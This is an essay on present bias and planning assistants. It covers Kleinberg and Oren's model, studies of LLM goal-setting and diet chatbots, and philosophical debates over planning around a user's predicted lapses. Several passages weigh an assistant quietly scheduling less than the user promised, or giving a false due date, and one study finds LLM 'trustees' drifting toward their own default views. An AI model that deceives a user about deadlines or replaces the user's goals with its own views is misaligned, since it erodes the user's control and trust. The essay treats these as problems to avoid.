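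In *Time-Inconsistent Planning*, Kleinberg and Oren (2014) represent a project as points joined by arrows. Each point is a stage of progress, and each arrow is a step with a cost. A walker tries to get from the start to the goal, where there is a reward. At every point, the walker compares all the remaining routes, counting the next step at full cost and multiplying all later costs and the reward by β. If the lowest total cost exceeds the discounted reward, they quit. Otherwise, they take the first step of that route and compare again at the next point. The walker is fully naive, and δ is 1.

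In the smallest example, a project's first step takes 1 unit of effort and its second takes 4. The reward is worth 7 units, and β is 0.5. At the start, the walker perceives the effort as 1 + 0.5 × 4 = 3 and the reward as 0.5 × 7 = 3.5, so they start. After the first step, they perceive the remaining effort as 4 and the reward as still 3.5, so they quit, having wasted 1 unit of effort. A sophisticated walker would foresee this and not start. They would save that unit but miss a project whose reward exceeds the total effort by 2.

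A planner can get this walker to the goal by dividing the work differently. If the steps cost 1.75 and 3.25, the walker perceives a remaining cost of 3.375 at the start and 3.25 halfway, both below 3.5. The original division failed because the first step was too small and left too much work for later.

Kleinberg and Oren also work out the best division for a group of people whose β is spread evenly between 0 and 1. If the whole task costs c, the reward is r and the planner can use k steps, the share of people who finish is

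(1 − c/r)^(1/k)

When a task takes 5 units of effort and the reward is worth 7, 29 percent of people finish it as a single step, 53 percent if it is split into two steps and 66 percent if it is split into three. Nobody quits partway, because the best split sets the difficulty of each step so that the same people would be stopped at every one, and those people never get past the first. The formula holds only if splitting a task adds no work, which is often untrue.

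Removing an option can help too. Kleinberg and Oren describe a student who has three weeks to do two projects. A week takes 1 unit of effort if she does no project, 4 if she does one and 9 if she does both. Passing the course is worth 16, and β is again 0.5. In the second week, she weighs doing one project now and one later at 4 + 2 = 6, and leaving both for later at 1 + 4.5 = 5.5, so she waits. In the last week, doing both projects takes 9 units of effort for a discounted reward of 8, so she drops the course. If the first project is due by the end of the second week, she can't leave both until the last week, and she finishes the course.

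Sometimes, though, the walker needs an option they will never use. Suppose the reward is 24, β is 0.5 and the first step takes 5 units of effort. The walker can then choose an ambitious route with steps of 12 and 1, or a gentler one with steps of 5 and 11. At the start, the ambitious route seems to take 11.5 units in total, just under the discounted reward of 12, while the gentler one seems to take 13. The walker therefore sets out, planning to take the ambitious route. After the first step, the rest of that route seems to take 12.5 units and the rest of the gentler one 10.5, so the walker switches to the gentler route and reaches the goal.

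They would never have started without the ambitious route, or if they had accurately forecast their own behavior. Kleinberg and Oren compare this to someone who takes up the violin hoping to become a concert violinist and ends up happy just to play. They point out that a designer could also use such false hopes to deceive people.

As β varies from 0 to 1, walkers in the model take at most as many different routes as there are arrows. For a project with 30 possible steps, planning software could therefore list every route a naive person might take, at most 30 in all, without knowing that person's β.

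### Guiding the walker, and what is hard to compute

*Present-Biased Optimization* (2020) describes work by Kleinberg, Oren and Raghavan on agents who overestimate or underestimate their own present bias. *The Price of Uncertainty in Present-Biased Planning* (2017) considers incentives such as rewards, deadlines and penalty fees, and notes that removing steps has a computational drawback.

In *How to guide a present-biased agent through prescribed tasks?* (2024), the planner wants the walker to complete particular steps on the way to the goal. In *Structural Approach to Guiding a Present-Biased Agent* (2026), Belova, Dementiev and colleagues look for the smallest number of steps the planner must remove or add. In their example, Bob, an engineer, has a β of 0.5 and can earn a reward of 36, which looks like 18 to him. His manager, Alice, wants him to fully evaluate the product. The table shows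 his main options.

| Route | Steps | Cost as it looks at the start | Full cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thorough, with the evaluation | 10, 10, 10 | 20 | 30 |
| Simplified | 10, 8, 8 | 18 | 26 |
| Shortcut | 10, 2, 10 | 16 | 22 |

Bob takes the shortcut. If Alice removes it, he takes the simplified route, which still skips the evaluation. She therefore also adds a link, with a weight of 1, from the end of the simplified route's first step to the thorough route. When Bob gets there, finishing the simplified route looks like 8 + 4 = 12 and crossing over looks like 1 + 10 = 11, so he crosses over and does the evaluation.

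Bob ends up doing 31 units of work, more than on any of his original routes. At the start, this path would have looked to him like 20.5 units, and he would have refused it. A sophisticated Bob would foresee the switch and turn the project down. Alice's plan therefore works only because Bob is naive, and it serves her goals more than his, much like the loan contracts that let lenders profit from borrowers' naivete.

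The plan would also fail if Bob's β were slightly lower. If it were 0.49 instead of 0.5, then once Alice had removed the shortcut, the simplified route would seem to Bob to take slightly more effort than the reward was worth, and he would quit before starting.

Finding the smallest set of changes can be impractical even when β and every cost are known exactly. Belova and colleagues prove that the problem is NP-hard, which means that no known method solves every large case in a reasonable time, even for graphs with a treewidth of 2. These graphs are only slightly more complicated than trees, where the problem is trivial because only one route leads to the goal. The earlier work had shown that the problem is hard even when no route has more than eight steps.

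Each change affects how the rest of the project looks from every earlier point, which makes the problem difficult. In the proof, the walker takes the required step only if the cost of a side branch exactly equals a target. If the branch costs more, they never set out in that direction, and if it costs less, they follow the branch instead. To hit the target, the planner has to pick one number from each of several lists so that the numbers add up to it.

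The problem becomes manageable when the graph is close to a tree and the remaining effort can take only a few values. For example, if the planner rates each step's effort as a whole number from 0 to 3 and every route has at most 20 steps, the remaining effort can take at most 61 values. A real assistant may have only rough ratings anyway. Estimating an individual's β is probably the larger obstacle, since economists struggle to do this even in controlled experiments.

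### Inferring what a person wants

Kleinberg and Oren's model takes the walker's preferences as given. Software that learns from a person's behavior has to infer their preferences, and lapses can lead to wrong inferences because such software usually assumes that people choose what is best for them, apart from random mistakes. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) describes an early program that also infers whether the person is naive or sophisticated.

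Their examples involve people walking to lunch. Alice sets out for a vegetarian cafe by the shortest route, passes a donut store and goes in. Beth, who has similar tastes, takes a longer route that avoids the store and reaches the cafe. The program uses hyperbolic discounting instead of β and δ. It divides the value of anything d steps away by 1 + kd, where a larger k means the person discounts more steeply.

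Suppose k is 1, the donut is worth 6 and the cafe is worth 10. When Alice is three steps from the donut store and five from the cafe, she values the donut at 6/4 = 1.5 and the cafe at 10/6 = 1.67, so she heads for the cafe. When she reaches the store's door, she values the donut at the full 6 and the cafe, still two steps away, at 3.3, so she now prefers the donut. Alice is naive and didn't expect this change, but Beth is sophisticated and avoids the street because she expects it.

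The program tries many combinations of tastes, beliefs, discounting and type (naive or sophisticated), and calculates how likely each is to have produced the observed path. If Alice is naive, she must prefer the cafe, because she headed there, but not strongly enough to resist the donut. A program that assumes consistent preferences has to treat part of her walk as a random mistake.

Evans and colleagues then gave the program three walks by the same person, two ending at the donut store and one at the cafe. A program that ignores time inconsistency concludes that the person prefers donuts, because they went there more often, and treats the cafe visit as noise. An assistant built on it would recommend more donuts to someone who may have been trying to avoid them. The program that allowed for lapses put the probability that the person prefers the cafe at 0.59, largely because the walk to the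 cafe took the long way around, as a sophisticated person's would.

That is only slightly better than a coin flip, and the figure depends on how much random error the program assumes. Evans and colleagues compared the program's inference with the judgments of 50 people who saw the same walks, and 54 percent of them also thought the person preferred the cafe. This shows that the program's inferences somewhat resemble people's, but neither can be checked for accuracy because the walkers were invented and had no real preferences.

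In another of their experiments, people saw a single walk and knew nothing about the walker. They attributed the walk more often to an ordinary preference or a false belief, such as not knowing about a closer donut store, than to temptation. The program ranked the explanations similarly, because temptation produces such a walk only if the walker's tastes fall within a narrow range. A few observations of behavior are seldom enough to show that someone lapsed, and Heidhues and Strack found the same for task completion dates.

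Current assistants can draw on much more information. *Toward Personalized LLM-Powered Agents* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reviews assistants that build a profile of each user from the user's history and from what they do and say during the current task, and use it in planning. It classifies preferences by whether the user stated them or the assistant inferred them, and by whether they concern the style of interaction or its subject.

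Neither distinction separates what a person wants in advance from what they want when the moment comes. Suppose a user asks on Monday for three gym sessions that week, then on Wednesday evening asks the assistant to move that day's session to Thursday. Both requests are stated preferences about the same subject. An assistant that treats the second request as an update to the first will learn that the user prefers to postpone exercise.

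### People who plan with language models

Wang and Liu (2025), in *Your plan may succeed, but what about failure?*, interviewed 14 people, aged 20 to over 80, while they used ChatGPT to plan their own goals, such as losing weight, managing anxiety and preparing to make films. Participants liked how ChatGPT broke a large goal into small tasks, and some said this gave them a sense of control or confidence.

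Users also found the plans generic and idealized. One user had to point out that a travel plan scheduled daytime activities for a night arrival, and another wanted a schedule that was realistic about free time. Wang and Liu concluded that ChatGPT's encouraging tone could hide signs of possible failure and make people overconfident. They recommend that planning tools point out likely obstacles and suggest what to do if the plan goes wrong.

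The interviews can't show whether ChatGPT made anyone's forecasts worse, because Wang and Liu had no comparison group and didn't observe whether people carried out their plans. The students in the planning experiments by Buehler and colleagues overlooked possible problems even without using software. Wang and Liu also turned off ChatGPT's memory, so it couldn't draw on earlier conversations.

Schimpf, Maier and colleagues (2026) ran a larger and better-controlled test, reported in *Supporting Effective Goal Setting with LLM-Based Chatbots*. In December 2024, they randomly assigned 543 people in the United Kingdom to one of five chatbots, which helped them set a personal goal and make an if-then plan for acting on it. An if-then plan links a cue to an action, as in "when I get home from work on Tuesday, I will put on my running shoes." The simplest chatbot worked like a form with two fixed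 questions. The others added scripted step-by-step guidance, and some also used GPT-4o to suggest examples, give feedback or both. Coders rated the goals and plans from 0 to 4, and participants rated their own intention to act.

| Chatbot | How specific the goal was | Quality of the if-then plan | Intention to act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Form only | 2.15 | 0.85 | 5.87 |
| Guidance | 2.74 | 2.11 | 5.56 |
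| Guidance and suggestions | 2.63 | 1.79 | 5.52 |
| Guidance and feedback | 3.41 | 3.29 | 5.36 |
| All three | 3.62 | 3.24 | 5.22 |

Feedback from the language model improved the plans a good deal, but scripted guidance alone produced about half of the gain in the quality of if-then plans. The scoring also favored the feedback chatbots, because coders gave points for things like a time frame and a measurable outcome, and these chatbots kept asking for them until the user supplied them.

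People who used the full chatbot had better plans but a significantly weaker intention to act than people who just filled in the form. Schimpf and colleagues suggest that working out the details made people notice the effort involved, or that the chatbot made the goal feel less like their own. If people noticed effort they had overlooked, their intentions may have become more realistic and less naive, but if they lost interest in the goal, the chatbot may have done harm. The researchers would have needed to track what people did afterward to tell which happened, but the study ended after one session of 10 to 15 minutes.

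Schimpf and colleagues cite an earlier study by Terblanche and colleagues that did look at whether people reached their goals. People who used a step-by-step chatbot did about as well as people with human coaches, and both did better than people who received only information.

In *When LLMs Can't Help*, Li, Balloccu and colleagues (2025) tracked participants' behavior in a seven-week trial of diet chatbots, which 81 people completed. Everyone recorded their meals in an app, and a rule-based chatbot summarized how their eating compared with their goals. For one group, a language model also reworded the chatbot's messages. Another group got the reworded messages plus counseling from a small language model (a version of Llama 3 8B) trained on examples of dietary struggles and supportive replies.

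The group with counseling missed its calorie goals by an average of 26.7 percent at the start and 23.4 percent in the last week. The group with only the rule-based chatbot went from 22.0 to 21.3 percent. The two groups' improvements did not differ by a statistically significant amount. Of 18 comparisons between groups on calories and nutrients, one was significant, about what chance alone would produce. The language model features didn't significantly improve people's mood either.

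This trial measured behavior, not just plans, but it used food diaries, which depend on people recording their own lapses. With fewer than 30 people per group, it could easily have missed a modest benefit. Every group had a chatbot, so the trial tested what the language model added, not whether diet chatbots work. Li and colleagues also didn't connect the counseling to the diaries, so a person who overate every Thursday got the same general advice as everyone else. Some participants complained about this.

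Both trials used 2024 models that are much weaker than current ones. A better model would probably write more realistic plans and more useful advice, but neither trial shows how much this would change what people do.

### How language models trade the present against the future

An assistant's advice might also reflect a time preference of its own. Mazyaki, Naghizadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance*, gave 12 language models choices between small amounts of money sooner and later. They calculated a discount factor from the point at which each model switched to the later payment. They then told the models to be future-oriented or present-oriented and measured how much the factor changed. The largest possible difference was 0.33, from 0.62 to 0.95.

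Only DeepSeek-reasoner and Grok-3-mini, both built for step-by-step reasoning, came close to that. GPT-4o discounted the future more when told to be future-oriented. Some models gave the same answer to every prompt, and others gave varying answers to the same question. When told to act as an AI assistant, the two models that followed the instructions made patient choices.

Mazyaki and colleagues didn't measure present bias. A single discount factor combines β and δ, and separating them would require offering the same choice both now and at a later date. The choices were also about money. Such choices are a poor guide to β even in people, and a language model gets nothing from a payment at any date. The results are more useful as a test of whether an assistant responds to a request such as "help me think long-term," which most of these models did not do reliably in 2025.

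### Forecasts or records

An assistant can schedule someone's week using their own forecasts or their past behavior. For the unpaid gym members in the experiment by Carrera and colleagues, a four-week schedule based on their forecasts would have been wrong by 4.3 visits on average, while one based on their attendance in the previous four weeks would have been wrong by 0.3.

Neither the goal-setting trial nor the nutrition trial compared plans based on people's forecasts with plans based on their records. A trial that did would randomly assign people to one kind of plan or the other, then measure what they did. The experiment in which Breig and colleagues showed students their past revisions came closest, but the students still made their own plans.

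A schedule that predicts behavior more accurately won't necessarily lead to better results. The gym members went about seven times but wanted to go almost twice as often. If an assistant had scheduled only seven visits, they might have gone to all seven, or they might have treated seven as the new target and gone four times. If it had scheduled 12, they might have gone nine times, or fallen behind in the first week and given up.

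## Arguments over planning around a user's predicted lapses

Suppose someone needs 12 hours to write a report and promises their planning assistant that they will work 3 hours a day for the last four days before it is due. They made the same promise for earlier reports but usually managed 2 hours a day. At that pace, they would do only 8 hours of work and miss the deadline. If the assistant planned for 2 hours a day instead, it would have them start two days earlier, and they would finish on time.

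A looser schedule might also lead the user to work less. If they do only 1.5 hours a day because the plan no longer requires much, they finish only 9 hours of work in six days and the report is late anyway.

| Work starts | At 1.5 hours a day | At 2 hours a day | At 3 hours a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four days ahead | 6 hours, late | 8 hours, late | On time |
| Six days ahead | 9 hours, late | On time | Two days early |
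| Eight days ahead | On time | Two days early | Four days early |

### The case for the record

For someone who can't bind himself in advance, Strotz recommended "the best plan among those that he will actually follow," an approach he called consistent planning. Plans a person would abandon are then ruled out, just like plans they can't afford. If a user will work only 2 hours a day, the four-day plan isn't an option, however good it looks.

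Strotz thought people would always prefer to bind themselves if they were certain about the future. In his view, they seldom do because their tastes and opportunities may change and they want to keep their options open. Starting early also keeps options open. If a user starts a 12-hour task six days before the deadline, expecting to work 2 hours a day, and then manages 3, they will finish two days early. If they start four days before the deadline and manage only 2 hours a day, they will miss it.

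To follow Strotz's advice, though, the assistant has to predict what the user will do under each plan, and the record covers only plans with a target of 3 hours a day. The user may be able to concentrate for only 2 hours a day whatever the target, in which case the six-day plan works. But they may instead do two thirds of whatever is planned. With a target of 2 hours, they would then work 80 minutes a day and again finish only 8 hours. Spreading the same 12 hours over more days would never help them, and the assistant would have to schedule 18 hours of work to get 12. The worry that a looser plan reduces effort therefore casts doubt on the forecast rather than on consistent planning.

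### The case for the promise

The user may have meant "I will work 3 hours a day" as a decision, not a prediction. If so, an assistant that quietly schedules 2 hours has failed to carry out an instruction rather than corrected a mistake. It has also treated the user's effort as something to forecast, when the user regards it as up to them.

This is a good argument against changing the plan without telling the user, but it doesn't show that the four-day plan is right. The user has also decided to hand in the report on time. If the record is a good guide, they won't carry out both decisions, and an assistant that simply accepts the promise in effect gives up on the due date.

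Low expectations may also be self-fulfilling. In Bénabou and Tirole's theory of willpower, people who lose confidence in themselves have less reason to resist temptation. Or someone who sees a forecast of 2 hours may feel that 2 hours is enough. Suppose the user always does three quarters of what the plan asks, and the assistant bases each new plan on the last result. It schedules 2 hours a day for this report, 1.5 for the next and about 1.1 for the one after. That third report would take almost 11 days even if the user met the target. Each result would seem to confirm that the user can't do more.

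Ambitious targets could do similar damage, because a user who misses a 3-hour target every day may stop taking targets seriously.

### Professor Procrastinate

Philosophers have debated a similar problem since the 1970s. Its best-known version is the case of Professor Procrastinate in Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter's *Oughts, Options, and Actualism* (1986). Holly Smith published the original in 1978. In the version in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Actualism and Possibilism in Ethics* (2019), a graduate student asks the professor to comment on a paper before a job talk. If the professor agrees and writes the comments, the student will get a first-rate job offer. If she declines, the student will get weaker comments elsewhere and a second-rate offer. If she agrees but doesn't write them, the student will get no offer. She could write the comments, but if she agrees, she won't.

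Actualists think the professor should decline, because they judge each option by what would happen if she took it. Possibilists think she should agree, because agreeing is part of the best course of action open to her.

The user's choice has the same structure. The best course is to start four days ahead and work 3 hours a day, which leaves two more days free. The next best is to start six days ahead and work 2 hours a day, and the worst is to start four days ahead but do only 8 hours in total. An actualist would tell the user to start six days ahead, while a possibilist would tell them to wait, since they could still work 3 hours a day. But if meetings or exhaustion make 3 hours impossible, both would recommend the earlier start, because possibilists too consider only what a person can do. The record alone doesn't show whether the user couldn't do more or merely didn't.

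Critics usually object that following possibilism can lead to the worst outcome. Possibilists reply that the professor has an unconditional obligation to agree and write the comments, but also a conditional obligation to decline, given that she won't write them.

Actualism has the opposite problem, because it seems to excuse bad conduct. The professor escapes a duty to help the student just by being unreliable. In a more extreme example, a murderer will kill ten people tomorrow unless he kills one today, although he could kill nobody on either day. Actualism seems to imply that he ought to kill one today. Possibilism can also be too lenient. Travis Timmerman and Philip Swenson describe a man who could play video games tonight and give money to charity tomorrow, but will give only if he spends tonight reading about charity. Possibilists have to permit the video games, because he could play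 them and still give.

In the report case, the user makes up for their own lapses by giving up two free days, so an early start hardly excuses them. The complaint is stronger when the burden falls on other people. If a colleague has to deliver data two days sooner because the user works slowly, the plan rewards the user's unreliability with time taken from the colleague.

Many people also find actualism more plausible when only the person's own interests are at stake. Christopher Woodard gives the example of a man who is afraid of flying and wouldn't board the plane even if he bought a ticket. It seems foolish to tell him to buy one on the grounds that he could board. Michael Zimmerman, a possibilist, replies that what the person can control matters in the same way whether or not other people's interests are at stake. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes intuitions about such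 cases as mixed.

Jackson and Pargetter, who are actualists, accept that the professor ought to decline and also ought to agree and write the comments. Although she can't do both, they argue in a passage quoted in *Chancy Decisions and Actualist Obligations* (2009) that she can still do everything required. If she agreed and wrote the comments, she would no longer have a reason to decline, since that reason was that she wouldn't write them. *The Stakes of the Actualism-Possibilism Dispute* (2009) explains that, on their view, what someone ought to do depends on which options the question covers. If the question is whether to start today or wait, the user should start today, but if it is how to spend the whole week, they should wait and then work 3 hours a day. These answers give little help to an assistant that has to produce a single schedule.

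Other philosophers take positions in between. Under Douglas Portmore's securitism, the only options that count are those a person could bring about through intentions they can form now, without holding unreasonable beliefs or desires. The professor should agree to write the comments if firmly deciding to today would get her to write them, and decline if no decision today would. Critics object that this still excuses people who wouldn't keep their resolutions. Michael McKinsey instead argues that the user's first duty is to do the best they can, and that if they won't, they have a further duty to do the next best thing.

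Securitism suggests that it is useful for an assistant to ask how often the user's resolutions work. If canceling their evening plans in advance has led the user to work 3 hours a day on several earlier occasions, they could secure the four-day plan by canceling their evening plans now. But if they have resolved to do better before every report and still worked 2 hours a day, another resolution is weak evidence that this time will be different.

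Most of this literature assumes there is a definite fact about what the professor would do. *Probabilism* proposes a solution for an open future, and its defenders argue it accounts for the intuitions on both sides. An assistant has to work with probabilities anyway, because a user who usually does 2 hours might do 3 this time.

### When someone else makes the plan

Suppose the professor asks for advice from a friend who knows that she won't write the comments. The friend should surely advise her to decline, and some actualists take this as evidence that she ought to decline. Fred Feldman, a possibilist, replies that advisers must also do the best they can, and the friend can't make the professor write the comments. If so, good advice may be false. For example, if a stubborn child always does the opposite of what they're told, and hundreds of lives depend on the child turning right, nobody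 should tell the child to turn right.

Actualists and possibilists can therefore agree on the date an assistant should recommend, because the assistant can't do the user's work. They may still disagree about whether that advice is true. An assistant that followed Feldman's reasoning might tell the user that the report takes six days, when it would take four if they kept their promise. A user who discovered this would have good reason to distrust the next plan. But the assistant can honestly tell the user that if they work 2 hours a day, as they usually have, they need to start six days ahead. Both sides can accept this statement because it is conditional.

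An adviser also influences the behavior they predict, as the example of the child shows. The assistant therefore needs to know how much the user will work after seeing the plan. If a 2-hour target would lead them to work 1.5 hours, the best advice may be to start eight days ahead, or to start six days ahead with a 3-hour target.

### Whose preference counts

On Sunday, the user wants to work 3 hours on Monday, but by Monday evening they want to stop after 2. The long-run criterion favors Sunday's preference. Strotz doubted that any such choice had a secure basis, because he thought a person over time was many people with competing interests. He compared them to brothers who share an estate. The oldest decides how to divide each year's income until he dies, and then the next oldest takes over with different favorites.

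As a practical rule, Strotz suggested trusting people's choices about the future unless they involve the near future. He thought Mr. Smith could weigh his interests in 1960 against those in 1970 as well as anyone, and he worried instead about decisions that bring pleasure soon and drawbacks later. By this rule, Sunday's plan deserves more trust than Monday evening's wish to stop. But Strotz was thinking of plans that start a couple of years ahead, and he called the ethical questions "basically unanswered if not unanswerable."

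In *Beyond Revealed Preference* (2008), Bernheim and Rangel tried to judge welfare without deciding which preference is the true one. In their approach, one option is clearly better than another only if the person never chooses the worse one when both are available. Some people would ignore the choice made in the moment because immediate temptation distorts it. Others would ignore the choice made in advance because people think about distant experiences too abstractly and appreciate them properly only when they are close. Bernheim and Rangel argue that choices alone can't settle this, so their basic criterion doesn't rank the options when the two choices conflict.

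This caution makes the criterion weak over long periods. In the β-δ model, a later reward is clearly better than one today by this criterion only if it still looks better after the person discounts it by β for every period of delay, instead of once. Suppose each period is a day, β is 0.95 and δ is 1. A reward 30 days away then has to be about 4.7 times as large as one today, while under the long-run criterion it only has to be larger.

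Bernheim and Rangel also offer a partial defense of the long-run criterion. Suppose welfare judgments consider only choices that settle the whole plan at once, not decisions made step by step. For ordinary decisions about spending over time, the best plan is then the one the person would choose at the first moment. That moment still gets extra weight, but this hardly matters if it is short. In the report case, if the first moment is Sunday evening, before any work is due, the user would choose 3 hours for each of the four days. If it is the first day of work, they would choose about 2.2 hours that day and 3.3 on each of the others, assuming β is 2/3 and the displeasure of a day's work rises with the square of the hours.

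A simpler defense is that Monday's preference is outnumbered, since the user wants to work 3 hours on Monday when asked on any earlier day. Bernheim and Rangel doubt this argument because preferences can be counted in many ways. Someone may face immediate decisions far more often than they make plans, and they may judge best in a situation that rarely occurs.

They are more confident about setting aside choices that rest on a misunderstanding, as when American visitors to Britain look the wrong way before crossing the road. People can misunderstand their options because they forget relevant facts or wrongly predict what their choices will lead to. A naive user wrongly predicts that choosing the four-day plan means finishing on time, when it means doing 8 hours of work. Their choice would deserve more weight if they made it after seeing their record. This reasoning doesn't require the assistant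 to decide whether Sunday or Monday is right.

The economist Robert Sugden has criticized most attempts to judge the welfare of inconsistent people for assuming that each person has a rational agent with stable preferences hidden inside. Thoma (2021) takes the criticism seriously but defends Bernheim and Rangel's approach. An assistant would be open to Sugden's objection if it claimed to serve the user's "real self", but it claims less than that if it only helps the user meet a date they chose themselves.

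### Delegates, trustees and changing preferences

Political theorists distinguish between representatives who act as delegates, doing what their constituents want, and those who act as trustees, using their own judgment about what is best for their constituents. In *From Delegates to Trustees*, Fulay, Zhu and colleagues (2025) tested language models in both roles, using 100 fictional voters with biographies. As a delegate, a model predicted how each voter would vote on a policy. As a trustee, it estimated how each outcome would affect the voter in the short and long term, and the researchers combined the estimates using different weights.

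Putting more weight on the long term moved the votes toward expert opinion where experts largely agree. Support for limiting carbon emissions rose from 75 percent to nearly 100 percent. But on contested policies, it moved the votes toward the model's default, which is how it voted when it had no voter to represent. GPT-4o's votes matched its default 63 percent of the time when it acted as a delegate and 83 percent when it acted as a trustee. Across the models, support for more immigration rose from 59 to 92 percent.

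The improvement on settled questions is less reassuring because the models' defaults already matched expert opinion there, so the same pull toward the default could explain both results. The voters were also fictional, so nobody could check whether the trustee votes would have served them better. Still, the experiment shows how a model's own views can influence its estimates of someone's long-term interests.

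A planning assistant isn't clearly a delegate or a trustee. A delegate could schedule either the 3 hours the user promised or the 2 hours they will probably choose on the day. Planning from the user's record takes some judgment, but only about how to reach the user's goal. An assistant would be acting much more like a trustee if it decided that the user would be better off sleeping than finishing the report, and the bias Fulay and colleagues found would be most worrying in that case.

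Any of these approaches may also change what the user wants. In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) argue that preferences change over time and through interaction with technology, rather than being fixed facts for software to discover. These preferences include immediate wants, practical goals, commitments tied to identity, and broader values. Even asking someone about their preferences can alter them. Kanwal and Tran therefore want designers to consider how a system shapes preferences over time and whether people would endorse the changes on reflection. The paper proposes a framework and does not test planning software.

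In the report case, after months of 2-hour plans, a user who wanted to work 3 hours might become content with 2. That could be a healthy adjustment or a loss of ambition. The assistant's records would look the same either way, so the user would have to judge. The records also stop being independent evidence of what the user can do once the assistant's plans have shaped them. To find out whether the user can do more, the assistant could occasionally suggest a higher target and explain why.

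### Ways of presenting the plan

An assistant could ask the user separately how much they would like to work and how much they expect to. Many people in the German survey about body weight gave a goal as their forecast, and asking both questions lets the user keep the two apart. But the forecast may still be too high. Suppose a task takes 12 hours, and the user hopes to work 3 hours a day, expects to work 2.5, and actually works 2. A plan based on the forecast starts five days ahead, so the user finishes only 10 of the 12 hours by the deadline.

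It could then show the user what they planned and what they did for earlier reports before they settle on a forecast. The user may know something that isn't in the record, such as that they were ill last time or have since given up a second job. They should be able to correct the record, though a naive user will find it easy to explain away every bad week.

Slack protects against ordinary variation as well as lapses. Suppose the user is equally likely to work 1 hour or 3 hours on any day, averaging 2. Their chance of finishing 12 hours of work is about 6 percent in four days, 66 percent in six days and 96 percent in eight. A six-day plan, based on the accurate average, would therefore fail about a third of the time.

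The assistant could also keep the 3-hour target, start six days ahead and label the last two days as spare. This respects the user's ambition and still works if they do only 2 hours a day, but they may treat the spare days as permission to relax. Giving them a false due date instead might prevent that for a while, but it would deceive them, and if they found out, they might start adding two days to every date.

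Finally, the assistant could lay out the four-day and six-day plans, estimate the chance that each will succeed, and let the user decide. They could then choose to take a risk to gain two free days. A naive user may still choose badly, but at least they will have seen the evidence.

A survey by Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026), in *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, gives some idea of how much control people want to keep. They asked 289 American adults with experience of AI about 45 tasks that an AI agent might do for them, with each person rating nine. Respondents wanted the agent to do the whole task in 15 percent of answers and none of it in 16 percent. They were most willing to delegate travel and communication, and least willing to delegate mental health and emotional support.

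In 77 percent of answers about how an agent should schedule appointments, people asked it to carry out the task itself. One person wanted it to find a time but ask for approval before confirming. Across all tasks, however, people explicitly asked for review, approval or the final say in only 8.8 percent of answers. This may understate the demand for control, because the question didn't mention it, and people who wanted no AI involvement weren't asked the question. Booking an appointment is also different from deciding how hard someone should work, so these answers are only a rough guide to what people would want from a planner.

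### Errors, privacy and incentives

A prediction that holds for most users with the same record can be wrong for a particular one. Suppose that, of 100 users who usually manage 2 hours a day, 20 would really work 3 this time. With the six-day plan, those 20 start earlier than they need to, while with the four-day plan, the other 80 miss the date. If missing the date is five times as bad as giving up two free days, the four-day plan makes sense only for someone with more than an 80 percent chance of keeping their promise. If missing it is only 25 percent worse, a chance above 20 percent is enough. The assistant needs to ask how much the date matters, because past working hours don't show that.

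Lapses are harder to predict for new users, because the assistant has no record of their behavior. It could use the average for similar people, but then it would be doubting someone's promise because of what others did. It would rely less on that average if it started with a cautious plan that had some slack, then revised it after a day or two of work.

Forecasting lapses can also require intimate information. To plan the report, the assistant needs only the hours the user planned to spend on earlier reports and the hours they actually worked, not what they did instead. A more detailed record might improve the forecast, but it would also show when the user is most likely to lapse, and advertisers and lenders would value that information.

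Wheeler and colleagues found that people worried most about privacy in personal finance and mental health. Once they accounted for trust in the agent and other factors, people with more privacy concerns were no less willing to delegate. Privacy may still matter to them, since people who worry about their data may trust the agent less to begin with. But the result suggests that willingness to delegate is a poor sign that people are comfortable with how a company will use their data.

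The company behind the assistant may not want the most accurate plan either. Wheeler and colleagues note that an agent can be competent and still serve its provider's commercial goals. A naive user comparing two assistants on Sunday may prefer the one that accepts the four-day plan, because it seems to offer two more free days. Lenders face a similar incentive when naive borrowers choose loans whose penalties they don't expect to pay. A company that earns money from time spent in its app is instead tempted to break the report into many small steps with frequent check-ins, whether or not they help the user finish. Companies could reduce both problems by publishing how often users meet the dates in their plans. They would also need to report how much slack those plans include, because any assistant can improve its success rate by telling everyone to start a month early.
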